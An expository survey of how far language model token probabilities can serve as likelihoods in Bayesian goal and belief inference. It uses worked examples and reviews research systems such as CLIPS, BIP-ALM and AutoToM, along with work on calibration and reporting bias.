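# How far language model token probabilities can be trusted as likelihoods in Bayesian inference

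## What must be true of a number before it can serve as a likelihood?

A large language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. In Bayesian inference, a person starts with some degree of belief in each of several hypotheses, observes something, and shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made the observation more probable. The probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true is called the likelihood of that hypothesis. Systems that interpret what people say can use a language model to supply likelihoods. For example, a household robot that hears a request has to work out what the speaker is trying to do. Its designers can list the possible goals, use a language model to get the probability of the request from a speaker with each goal, and put those numbers into Bayes' rule. Under probability theory, a number must meet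 certain conditions to serve as a likelihood. Developers train language models to predict and write text, not to supply likelihoods, so the output may or may not meet those conditions.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Byte-pair encoding is a widely used way of choosing them. It starts from single characters, replaces the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text with a new symbol, and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede". The procedure yields tens of thousands of tokens on a large collection of English text. Most common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several.

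At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these add up to one. The chain rule of probability turns them into a probability for a whole text. If x is the text so far and y is a continuation of T tokens, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose that after some prompt a language model gives the tokens "pass", "the" and "salt" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, each conditional on the words before it. The probability of the sequence is their product, 0.01. For longer texts the product becomes tiny, so people usually add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives a total in nats. In this example the total is −1.6 − 0.7 − 2.3 = −4.6 nats. A sentence of twenty tokens with a probability of about 0.22 each comes to −30 nats, or roughly one chance in ten trillion. Such a low probability is normal,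 because people can say a great many things and any exact wording is rare.

Strictly, 0.01 is the probability that the continuation begins with "pass the salt", which includes longer continuations such as "pass the salt, please". The probability of exactly "pass the salt" is 0.01 times the probability that a special end symbol comes next. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) calls the first quantity the prefix probability and only the second the probability of the string.

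What token probabilities estimate depends on how the model was trained. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model to give the highest possible average log-probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text. Baptista and colleagues show that this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the text and the model. A flexible enough model at the minimum would reproduce the text's conditional probabilities exactly. A model with only this training is called a base model, and its token probabilities estimate how text of a given kind continues. Even in the ideal case, they would not be the frequencies of human speech in general, because developers filter the collection and rebalance it to improve test scores.

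Most of the models that people talk to have had further training, or post-training. Developers may fine-tune the model on a smaller set of texts for particular tasks, with the same objective as before. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes texts and a reward function, standing in for human preferences, scores them. The training then maximises

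expected reward − β × (divergence from the earlier model)

where β sets how strongly the second term holds the model near its starting point. The result still gives every token a probability, and these still add up to one. But a text now gains probability by earning reward, however often or seldom people write it, so the training no longer supports reading the number as an estimated frequency.

### One update, worked through

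Bayes' rule connects three quantities. The prior P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, the likelihood P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior P(h | e) is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Newcomers often confuse the likelihood with the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American mortality figures for 2000. About 57% of those who died that year were 75 or older, while about 8.2% of people of that age died. If the hypothesis is that a randomly chosen American died, and the evidence is that this person was 75 or older, the likelihood is 0.57 and the posterior is 0.082.

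The denominator P(e) is hard to get, because it is the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis there is. Dividing the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for another removes it:

P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

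Suppose the robot considers two goals, baking a cake and making tea, and assigns them equal probability. The person says, "Could you hand me the big bowl from under the sink?" The system puts a description of the first goal in front of this sentence, adds up the log probabilities of the sentence's tokens, and gets −30 nats. With the second goal in front, it gets −32. The difference of 2 nats gives a likelihood ratio of e² ≈ 7.4. Because the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are also about 7.4 to 1 for baking, a probability of 88%. If tea had initially been four times as probable as baking, the posterior odds would be about 1.85 to 1 for baking, or 65%.

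The 88% holds only among the goals on the list. If the designers forgot a third goal, washing the dishes, which was as probable beforehand as the other two and gives the sentence a log probability of −28 nats, adding it lowers the probability of baking from 88% to about 12%. Making the first two numbers more accurate would not have revealed the omission.

### Three requirements

For the calculation to deserve its result, the numbers in the place of the likelihoods should meet three conditions:

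- For each hypothesis, the probabilities of all the possible observations add up to one.
- The ratios between hypotheses are right. A factor common to all the hypotheses does no harm.
- Several pieces of evidence are multiplied together only if they are independent given the hypothesis, or if each one is conditioned on those before it.

Without the first condition, a hypothesis can gain support regardless of the evidence. If every score under "baking" is twice what it should be, the scores under that goal add up to two instead of one, and each utterance multiplies the odds on baking by an extra factor of two, whatever its content. After ten utterances, the odds are 1,024 times too high.

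A language model comes close to meeting this condition by construction, because its next-token probabilities add up to one at every step. But the probabilities of all finite strings can still add up to less than one. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) describes a toy model with two letters in which "b" can only be followed by another "b", so a string never ends once a "b" appears. The probability missing from the finite strings belongs to these infinite ones.

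A more common mistake is to misjudge which observations were possible. Suppose the robot asks a question, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01 if the person is baking, because bakers in the model's text tend to answer at length. If the person is making tea, it gives each answer 0.3. If the person was free to say anything, a bare "yes" favours tea by 15 to 1. If the robot had offered only a "yes" button and a "no" button, the two probabilities for each activity would have to be rescaled to add up to one. The probabilities of "yes" would then be 0.67 for baking and 0.5 for tea, and the same answer would favour baking by 4 to 3. Both calculations start from the same token probabilities, and choosing the right one requires knowing which answers the person could give, which the model's output does not show.

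The posterior depends directly on the ratio condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, individual likelihoods matter only through their ratios. So a model may be far off about how often people talk in a certain way and still give an exactly correct posterior. If the speaker uses a dialect that is scarce in the training text, and this lowers both scores by 7 nats, to −37 and −39, the odds are still 7.4 to 1. An error in only one score does not cancel. If the baking score were 2 nats too high, an error of less than 7%, that alone could account for the entire preference for baking.

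The first condition, that the scores add up to one, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct posterior. Scores that are too high or too low by the same factor under every hypothesis generally don't add up to one but still give the correct posterior, and scores that do add up to one can still have the wrong ratios. The condition is still worth requiring because a designer can check it, at least when there are few possible observations, whereas checking a ratio requires knowing how people with each goal really speak.

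Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives a simple case in which multiplying likelihood ratios is the right way to combine evidence. One of two friends, Andrew or Betty, is coming to the airport, with even odds. A blue car is half as likely if the driver is Betty, a honk is four times as likely, and an early arrival is twice as likely. If these three facts are independent given who is driving, the ratios multiply to 4 to 1 for Betty, or 80%. The calculation still holds if honking and arriving early tend to go together over many trips because Betty does both more often than Andrew.

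Speech seldom comes in such separate pieces. Suppose the person in the kitchen gets no answer and repeats the request for the bowl. Counting the second request as fresh evidence with the same ratio would raise the odds from 7.4 to about 55 to 1. But a person who was not heard will repeat the request whatever the goal, so the second utterance, given the first, has a ratio close to 1 and the odds should hardly move. The general rule is

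P(e₁ and e₂ | h) = P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | e₁ and h)

and a language model can follow it if the system leaves the earlier utterances in the prompt when it scores the later ones. The chain rule does exactly this for the tokens within a sentence. They are anything but independent, and multiplying their probabilities is legitimate only because each factor takes account of the tokens before it. Correct bookkeeping does not make the factors accurate, though, and small errors in many of them can add up.

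### Calibration and coherence

Researchers who ask whether a model's probabilities are any good usually test one of two properties, and neither is the same as being a good likelihood. A forecaster is well calibrated, in the example of Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if 30% of the events that got a probability of 30% turn out to happen. For a model that answers questions, with confidence p in each answer, the condition given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is

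P(the answer is correct | the confidence is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

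ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of these are right, a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and a model can bring it to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Only the true probabilities minimise its expected value, so a constant confidence does not achieve the best expected score unless every prediction is equally likely to be right.

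Probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another, whatever the facts are. For instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example of calibration without coherence. An event happens half the time. When asked whether it will happen, a predictor answers 1 or 0 and is always right. When asked whether it will fail to happen, the predictor always answers ½. Each kind of answer is perfectly calibrated on its own, but on any single occasion the two add up to 1½ or ½ instead of 1. Conversely, a forecaster in a desert where it rains one day in ten, who every morning gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1, is coherent but badly miscalibrated.

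Kato proves that if every kind of answer is calibrated, the answers must be coherent on average, as they are in the first example, where both average ½. Incoherence that remains after averaging therefore proves miscalibration, and it can be found without knowing what really happened, an advantage of coherence checks that *Beyond Calibration* (2026) also describes. Coherence gives no comparable proof of calibration. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, but the forecaster in the desert who expects rain on nine days out of ten can also expect to be well calibrated.

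Probabilities that sum to one and are calibrated may still be unusable as likelihoods. Suppose that people who are baking mention flour in 30% of their requests, people making tea mention it in 2%, and the two goals are equally common. A model whose output does not depend on the goal in its prompt could assign 16% to "mentions flour" and 84% to "does not mention flour". These probabilities sum to one, and they are calibrated because 16% of all requests do mention flour. But the model's likelihood ratio for a mention of flour is 1, while the true ratio is 15. A robot that relied on these probabilities would learn nothing about a person's goal, however many requests it heard.

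## Which systems use token probabilities as likelihoods, and how?

Several research systems use token probabilities in Bayes' rule to infer what a person wants or believes. They build on Bayesian inverse planning, which cognitive scientists developed, originally without language models, to model how people infer one another's goals. The systems differ in how much of the calculation the language model does and in which text it scores.

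### Planning in reverse

A planner is a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal. Inverse planning runs the reasoning backwards. The observer lists the goals a person might have (and the beliefs, where these matter), computes how probable the person's actions would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule. A common formula for the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in situation s is

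P(a | s, g) = exp(−β × C(s, a, g)) / Σₐ′ exp(−β × C(s, a′, g))

Here C is the total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action, and the sum runs over every available action. β sets how reliably people choose the action with the lowest C. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose that action.

Suppose Alice stands on an open grid, with a gold trophy two steps east of her and a bronze trophy five steps south. She takes one step south. If she wants the bronze trophy, this step keeps her total route at 5 steps, while any other direction makes it 7, so with β = 1 the step has a probability of 0.71. If she wants the gold trophy, the step is a detour with a probability of 0.10. The likelihood ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, and even odds become 88% for bronze. With β = 0.5 the ratio would be 2.7, and with β = 2 it would be 55, so the observer's certainty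 about bronze depends heavily on β.

The formula divides by a sum over all available actions, so the probabilities under each goal add up to one. Whether the ratios are right depends on whether people plan like this.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, took likelihoods only from the planner. They wrote 18 short descriptions of a game show in which Alice heads for one of three trophies, some of them behind locked doors. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into planning code for the layout, the rule for which keys open which doors, and Alice's moves. The system discards code that does not run, builds a map that fits the description, and computes the posterior with the formula above. Token probabilities affect the posterior only through the translation that GPT-3.5 produces.

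NIPE's posteriors had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions directly, their correlations were 0.66 and 0.10. GPT-4 did worst when the rules were unusual, with a correlation close to zero where a key opened only doors of a different colour. In another item, Alice started three steps north of a silver trophy and five steps north of a bronze one, then walked four steps south. People and NIPE chose bronze because she had walked past the silver trophy, but both GPT models favoured silver.

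This design requires someone to describe the domain's possible actions formally. If a translation runs but misrepresents a sentence, the planner computes a precise posterior for the wrong situation. The design also can't treat an utterance as evidence in its own right, because a planner can give the probability of a step on a grid but not of "Can you pass me the red key?"

### CLIPS: how probable is the instruction?

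Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, use a language model for exactly that number and leave the rest to a planner. In their main test, a person and a robot share a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems, one of which the person wants. The person takes some steps and then gives an instruction. The system, CLIPS, works out the likelihood of the instruction as follows:

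1. For each candidate goal, a planner computes a joint plan for the person and the robot.
2. CLIPS picks out the actions that people tend to mention, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and forms combinations of up to three. Each combination becomes a command in a formal notation, for example that the robot should hand over a key whose colour is red.
3. The language model's prompt contains 18 examples of commands with their English versions, followed by one candidate command. The string it scores is the instruction that the person actually gave.
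4. CLIPS averages these scores over the commands that the plan could have produced:

P(instruction | plan) = Σ P(instruction | command) × P(command | plan)

CLIPS uses the score without rescaling it over a list of possible instructions, so the alternatives are all the texts that could follow the prompt. It multiplies the score by the planner's probability for the person's steps, then normalizes the product jointly over the candidate goals and a few assumptions about action costs.

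Suppose the plan for the red gem allows two equally probable commands, to hand over a red key and to unlock a red door. "Can you pass me the red key?" has a log probability of −4 nats given the first command and −11 given the second. The average probability is about 0.0092, almost all of it from the first command. If the log probabilities for the blue gem's two commands are −9 and −12 nats, the average probability is about 0.000065, and the instruction favours red by about 140 to 1. But if the red plan had allowed ten equally probable commands, and only one fitted the instruction, the ratio would be about 28 to 1. The likelihood therefore depends on the designers' rules for listing commands as well as on the language model.

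The language model's task here is fairly easy. It isn't given the goal and only has to assign probabilities to the ways people might phrase a given command. If there are three red keys on the grid, the instruction gets the same score for each, so the system has to use the plans and the person's steps to infer which key the person means.

CLIPS does not count the robot's own actions as evidence about the person's goal. If the robot had stood still so far and treated its inaction as part of the person's plan, it would infer that the person's goal required no help.

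Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, the 6.7-billion-parameter curie and the later davinci-002, because fine-tuning on instructions or preferences can make the probabilities overconfident. For a rival system that interprets instructions literally, they used a fine-tuned model because it put more of the posterior on the intuitively correct commands. When OpenAI withdrew that model, they sharpened a base model's distribution instead. They chose how sharp the scores should be by looking at the resulting inferences, which is sensible engineering, but they didn't check the scores against how often people phrase a command in a given way.

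Over 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74. People gave it 0.67, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gave it 0.29 when asked directly. Guessing would give 0.25. CLIPS reached 0.31 with the person's steps alone, 0.55 with the instruction alone and 0.74 with both, so the instruction scores carried a lot of correct information. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, it averaged 0.25 with the steps alone, 0.37 with the instruction alone and 0.63 with both over 25 problems. The gap between CLIPS and GPT-4V is harder to interpret than these differences, because GPT-4V had to read the grid from a picture and often misplaced the keys and doors, whereas CLIPS received the exact layout.

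CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in one of the 30 problems, and a robot acting on that posterior confidently did the wrong thing. The person had taken an inefficient route to the true goal, so the error came from the planner's assumption of near-rational behaviour, not from the token probabilities.

### BIP-ALM: how probable is the action?

A language model can also replace the planner. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 134 videos in which a simulated person searches an apartment for an object, with text descriptions and 600 two-option questions about the person's goals and beliefs. In one video, Emily passes a wine glass without picking it up and heads for a part of the kitchen where a cupcake is in the microwave. The question is whether she wants the cupcake or the glass.

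BIP-ALM first converts the video and the text into symbols for where things are and what the person did. It then fills in a prompt with four labelled fields: a hypothetical goal, the state of the apartment, the places where the person thinks the object might be, and an empty field for the action. It scores the string for the action the person took, such as opening the microwave, under each of two hypotheses. It multiplies the ratio of these scores by the corresponding ratios for the earlier actions and by a term for how the person's belief changed. The method as described compares only the two hypotheses and does not rescale the scores over the actions that the person could have taken.

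To represent the belief that there is no glass in the microwave, BIP-ALM deletes the microwave from the list of places in the prompt. It then compares the effect on the action's probability with the effect of deleting other places instead. If deleting the microwave lowers the probability the most, its answer is that the person thinks the glass is in the microwave. This ranking is enough to answer a two-option question, but it is not a posterior.

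Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion), on 20,000 examples from 1,000 other simulated videos. Each example gives a state, a goal and a belief, and the model learns to predict the next action. A model trained this way estimates how often someone with that goal and belief takes that action, which is what a likelihood should be. However, a planner chose the simulated person's actions in the training data, so the model has learned a fast imitation of a planner. To test whether the method also works for human actions, Jin and colleagues had three volunteers steer the character through two new apartments. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 correctly answered 77.0% of the 120 questions about these videos, close to its 76.7% on the main test.

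Without fine-tuning, the same method with LLaMA 2 scored only 59.7%. On questions where the person opens a container and closes it again without taking anything, it scored 29.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The person must be looking for something that was not in the container, but the likelihood ratios usually favored the object inside it. Fine-tuning raised the score on these questions to 72.0%.

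A larger model does not remove the need for this training. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models of different sizes in the same role without fine-tuning. The model with 405 billion parameters scored 69.4%, only about four points more than the one with 8 billion, and it scored only 21.3% on the open-and-close questions. Fine-tuning the smaller model on its own raised its score from 65.2% to 75.7%.

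Their system, a scalable Bayesian planner, transfers the effect of this training to the large model without training the large model itself:

P(action) = P_large(action) × [P_small, tuned(action) / P_small, untuned(action)] / Z

As in BIP-ALM, the models score an action given a state, a goal and a belief. Z is a constant that makes the action probabilities add up to one. Suppose the large model gives "open the cabinet" and "walk to the fridge" 0.5 each, the tuned small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the untuned small model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The bracketed ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities then doubles the first action's score and divides the second's by three, and after normalization the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14. With the 405-billion-parameter model, this method raised accuracy to 81.3%. Accuracy stayed close to 80% when the researchers moved the stories to settings absent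 from the training data, such as a medieval castle or outer space.

It is less clear that the likelihoods improved as much. After the small model learned to predict actions, a second round of training made it assign higher probability to short, successful actions than to long-winded or failed ones. But people sometimes fail, so a likelihood for their behaviour has to give failed actions some probability too.

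### AutoToM: is the action likely?

The systems above work only where someone has decided in advance which variables matter. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves this decision to the language model too. GPT-4o reads a story and a question, extracts the observable events, proposes the relevant hidden variables (what the person saw, believes or wants), and suggests a few possible values for each. It also supplies a probability for every link between the variables. Ordinary code then multiplies these probabilities and sums over the variables the question isn't about.

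AutoToM begins with a small model of the latest event and checks how certain the answer is. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier event. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging a bouquet. The first model leaves out her action and gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. Once AutoToM adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability rises to 97%.

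AutoToM stops its search when the uncertainty of the posterior, plus a small penalty for each hidden variable, falls below a threshold. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, it can stop once one answer has a posterior probability of about 67%. Because this rule uses a confident posterior as the sign that enough evidence has been considered, the search will stop too early if the probabilities from GPT-4o are too extreme.

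AutoToM puts the action in the prompt, along with the goal and the belief, and asks the language model to answ"A" if the action is likely or "B" if it is unlikely. The model therefore chooses between two letters instead of scoring the text of the action. The paper doesn't specify how the answer becomes a number, but the number is presumably the probability of "A".

On that reading, the number is a judgement about the action, not the action's probability. Suppose a man who wants wine is sure that it is in the fridge, so he will almost certainly go there. If he wants a glass instead, it could be in any of ten places, including the fridge, so he goes to the fridge first about one time in ten. A trip to the fridge therefore favours wine over a glass by about 10 to 1. But if someone asks whether the trip is likely, "yes" is a reasonable answer in both cases, and the ratio comes out near 1. One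 of the prompts even includes an instruction to count an action as likely if it is possible but not certain. These numbers are useful for ruling out goals that do not fit the action at all, but poor for weighing several goals that do. They also break the requirement that the probabilities of all possible observations add up to one, since ten different actions can all be "likely".

The method nevertheless answers questions well. Across five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9% and GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%. This is the fairest of the comparisons with asking a model directly, because AutoToM also uses GPT-4o and starts from the same text. Its advantage was small on short everyday stories (86.9% against 82.4%) and large on questions about what one person thinks another thinks, nested up to four levels deep (72.5% against 50.0%). A Paper Notes summary of the later conference version of *AutoToM*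 gives averages of 82.4% for AutoToM and 73.9% for o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Without any Bayesian method, o3-mini closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and AutoToM.

### How much accuracy reveals about the likelihoods

Because all of these systems except CLIPS and NIPE took the MMToM-QA test, their scores can stand side by side. Guessing gives 50%.

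| | Video and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4V (video and text) or GPT-4 (text), direct question | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o, direct question | 44.0% | – |
| o3-mini, direct question | – | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct question | – | 61.5% |
| BIP-ALM, LLaMA 2 without fine-tuning | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| BIP-ALM, LLaMA 2 with fine-tuning | 76.7% | 70.5% |
| AutoToM | 75.5% | – |
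| Scalable Bayesian planner | 81.3% | 77.8% |

The models in the direct-question rows date from 2023 to early 2025. Much stronger models now exist, so these rows don't show how well direct questions would work today. Within that period, a model with 7 billion parameters that only had to score actions beat far larger models that had to answer the whole question. The likelihood ratios must therefore have favored the correct hypothesis most of the time.

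Accuracy says little about whether a system's likelihood ratios are the right size. With even priors and two options, a system answers correctly whenever its ratio is on the right side of 1. Suppose the true ratio is 7.4, which gives a posterior of 88%. A system whose scores are too flat might produce the cube root of that ratio, 1.9, and a posterior of 66%. A system whose scores are too sharp might produce its cube, about 400, and a posterior of 99.8%. Both would choose the same answer as a system with the true ratio, so all three would have the same accuracy.

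Published examples suggest that differences of this order occur in practice. In a case that Jin and colleagues present as a success, Elizabeth is looking for a water glass and is about to open the microwave. BIP-ALM correctly infers that she thinks there is a glass inside, with a likelihood ratio of 1.82, which gives a posterior of 65% from even odds. Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe almost the same situation, in which Mark is looking for salmon and is about to open a microwave. AutoToM also answers correctly, but with a posterior of 99.8%, or odds of about 500 to 1. The details of the two cases differ, but hardly by enough to justify such a gap. BIP-ALM gets 80% of the belief questions right and AutoToM 89%, so BIP-ALM would be underconfident and AutoToM overconfident if these examples were typical, which two examples cannot establish.

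The posterior is clearly too weak in another of BIP-ALM's successes. Karen opens an oven that contains a plate, closes it, and takes nothing. The ratio in favour of her wanting salmon rather than a plate is 1.32, a posterior of 57%. Most observers would be nearly sure that she did not want the plate. An error of 0.3 nats in either score would have reversed the answer.

The benchmark's questions make such weaknesses hard to see. Each one pairs a hypothesis that fits the person's behaviour with one that a simulation of the person has ruled out. A system that can tell possible from impossible will therefore do well, even if it cannot tell which of several possible goals is probable. In a real household, the problem would often be harder because several goals would fit what the person has done.

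The other measures reported for CLIPS and NIPE also have gaps. Overconfidence can raise the average probability given to the true goal, which is 0.74 for CLIPS. If the evidence leaves two goals at 70% and 30%, a system that reports those probabilities gives the true goal 0.58 on average, while a system that always puts 100% on the more probable goal averages 0.70. The Brier score would penalise the second system. CLIPS's lead over people on average probability could therefore come from better inferences or only from more confident ones. Correlation with people's ratings, 0.93 for both CLIPS and NIPE, does not change if a system moves all its probabilities halfway towards their average. It also compares the system with what people infer, and people in the CLIPS experiment were often unsure or wrong about the goal.

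## Does the probability of a sentence tell us the probability of what it says?

CLIPS scores an instruction that a person gave, and BIP-ALM scores a sentence describing what a person did. In both cases, the language model returns the probability that a string follows a prompt. For the instruction, this is the kind of probability used in Bayes' rule, because the string itself was observed. For the action, it may not be, because how often people write about an action can differ greatly from how often they do it.

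### One coin, three distributions

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues against using token probabilities as probabilities of events in the world. It separates three distributions that researchers often treat as one. The completion distribution is over what people write after a given text, the response distribution is over the answers a model should give to do well on a question, and the event distribution is over what happens in the world.

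Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Given the text "She tossed the coin and it came up", a perfect completion model assigns "heads" a probability equal to how often it follows in such sentences. Writers may mention heads more often than coins land that way, so that probability could be 80%.

If a user instead asks the model to guess the next toss and counts correct guesses, the best policy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right 60% of the time. A model that answered "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" otherwise would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that guesses optimally therefore gives the token "heads" a probability of 1.

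The user can get 0.6 by asking for the probability itself, which then appears as a number in the text of the answer. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, and other researchers call the result a verbalized probability. The three models' figures for heads are 0.8, 1 and 0.6, even though none of the models has made a mistake.

Wagner and Abend trace the differences to whoever produces the text. A writer who sees every toss and always reports it truthfully will write "heads" 60% of the time, and a model that fits such writers perfectly recovers the frequency of the event. A writer who has not seen the toss must turn a belief into a word, and the probability of the word is

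P("heads" | prompt) = Σ_f P(f | prompt) × P(f(belief) = "heads")

where each f is a policy for choosing what to write. To guarantee that this equals 0.6, the writer must believe the right probability and must also write "heads" on exactly 60% of occasions, which nobody trying to guess correctly would do. So even a base model can properly give "heads" a probability near 1 if the prompt resembles texts in which people make predictions.

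### What people leave out

Even writers who saw what happened leave some of it out, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Most people would say that bananas are typically yellow, but *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Someone who treated the uses of these two phrases as a sample of bananas would conclude that 81% were green. Writers mention the colour when it tells the reader something, and readers already assume that a banana is yellow.

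Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with how often a collection of books mentions those colours. In the books, a colour word comes before the object's name in about 6% of mentions if the object has one typical colour, such as a carrot, and in about 20% if it can have any colour, such as a shirt. For objects with one typical colour, the colour the books mention most is the typical one only 44% of the time. The small language models of the time did no better, with 43% for RoBERTa and 40% for GPT-2.

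Events can also be more common in text than in the world. Motorcycle crashes may well be more common than plane crashes, but plane crashes appear far more often in news text, an example that *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes from earlier work on reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that how often text describes an event does not reliably predict how often the event occurs, and that large models overcome this only to some extent.

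Larger models did much better on colours. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave models sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of the 11 colour words. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 chose the right colour for 82% of the objects with one typical colour, and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for 81%. Both models' probabilities also followed the human ratings more closely than the counts from books.

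This shows that a model can learn the colour of bananas from text that rarely mentions it, but the completion distribution may still be biased. The prompt is about *most* bananas, and people who write such sentences state the ordinary colour. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what a word like "most" signals. If the prompt were "On the table lay a", and the training text resembled Google Books, a perfect model of text would still give "green banana" a higher probability than "yellow banana". A model that predicted text more accurately would reproduce this bias more closely, so a designer who wants the facts has to choose a prompt that people continue by stating them.

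### Is overconfidence a category error?

Many studies have found that models trained to follow instructions are overconfident, meaning that they give their answers a higher probability than the share of such answers that are correct. Researchers usually report this as a failure of calibration, which Wagner and Abend call a category error. If a model's best guess at someone's birth date has a 60% chance of being right, and the aim is to answer correctly, the model should give that date every time. Its token probability should then be close to 1 while its accuracy is 60%, and this gap is the intended result of the training.

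The opposing view starts from a case that Wagner and Abend accept, in which the text consists of faithful reports. They consider this uncommon, but much factual writing comes close to it. People who write "The capital of Burkina Faso is" generally know how the sentence ends. If a model hasn't learned the capital, its uncertainty about the next word comes only from its uncertainty about the fact, so in this case the probability of the text should match the model's confidence in the fact.

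Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why training could calibrate a model's confidence in its answers. If a model gives its most probable answer 70%, counting all the ways of phrasing it, but such answers are right only 60% of the time, then lowering the probability in all those cases would make the model better at predicting the text. They prove that a model's confidence in its most probable answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They conjecture that ordinary text training makes all the adjustments that are easy to learn, which should include this one as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how probable each answer is.

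Their experiments fit the theory. They ran over 650 evaluations on models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each trivia or maths question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the fraction in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters.

This counts against the broad form of Wagner and Abend's claim. The prompts contained a question and five answered examples, a format Wagner and Abend associate with the response distribution, but the probabilities were not concentrated on the best guess. The claim fits models with reward-based post-training better, since these were often overconfident. On maths problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right on the easier problems,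 but it made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers.

Being calibrated about settled facts is different from knowing how often something happens. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tests something closer to the second. It describes individual respondents to a large US census survey, asks a multiple-choice question about each one, and compares the answer's token probabilities with the survey data. The probabilities were strongly predictive but widely miscalibrated. Instruction-tuned models were overconfident, as in other studies, while base models consistently overstated the uncertainty. The miscalibration can be extreme for a fair coin toss, where no fact is settled in advance. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), Toney-Wails and Wails found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek gave "heads" a probability of almost 1.

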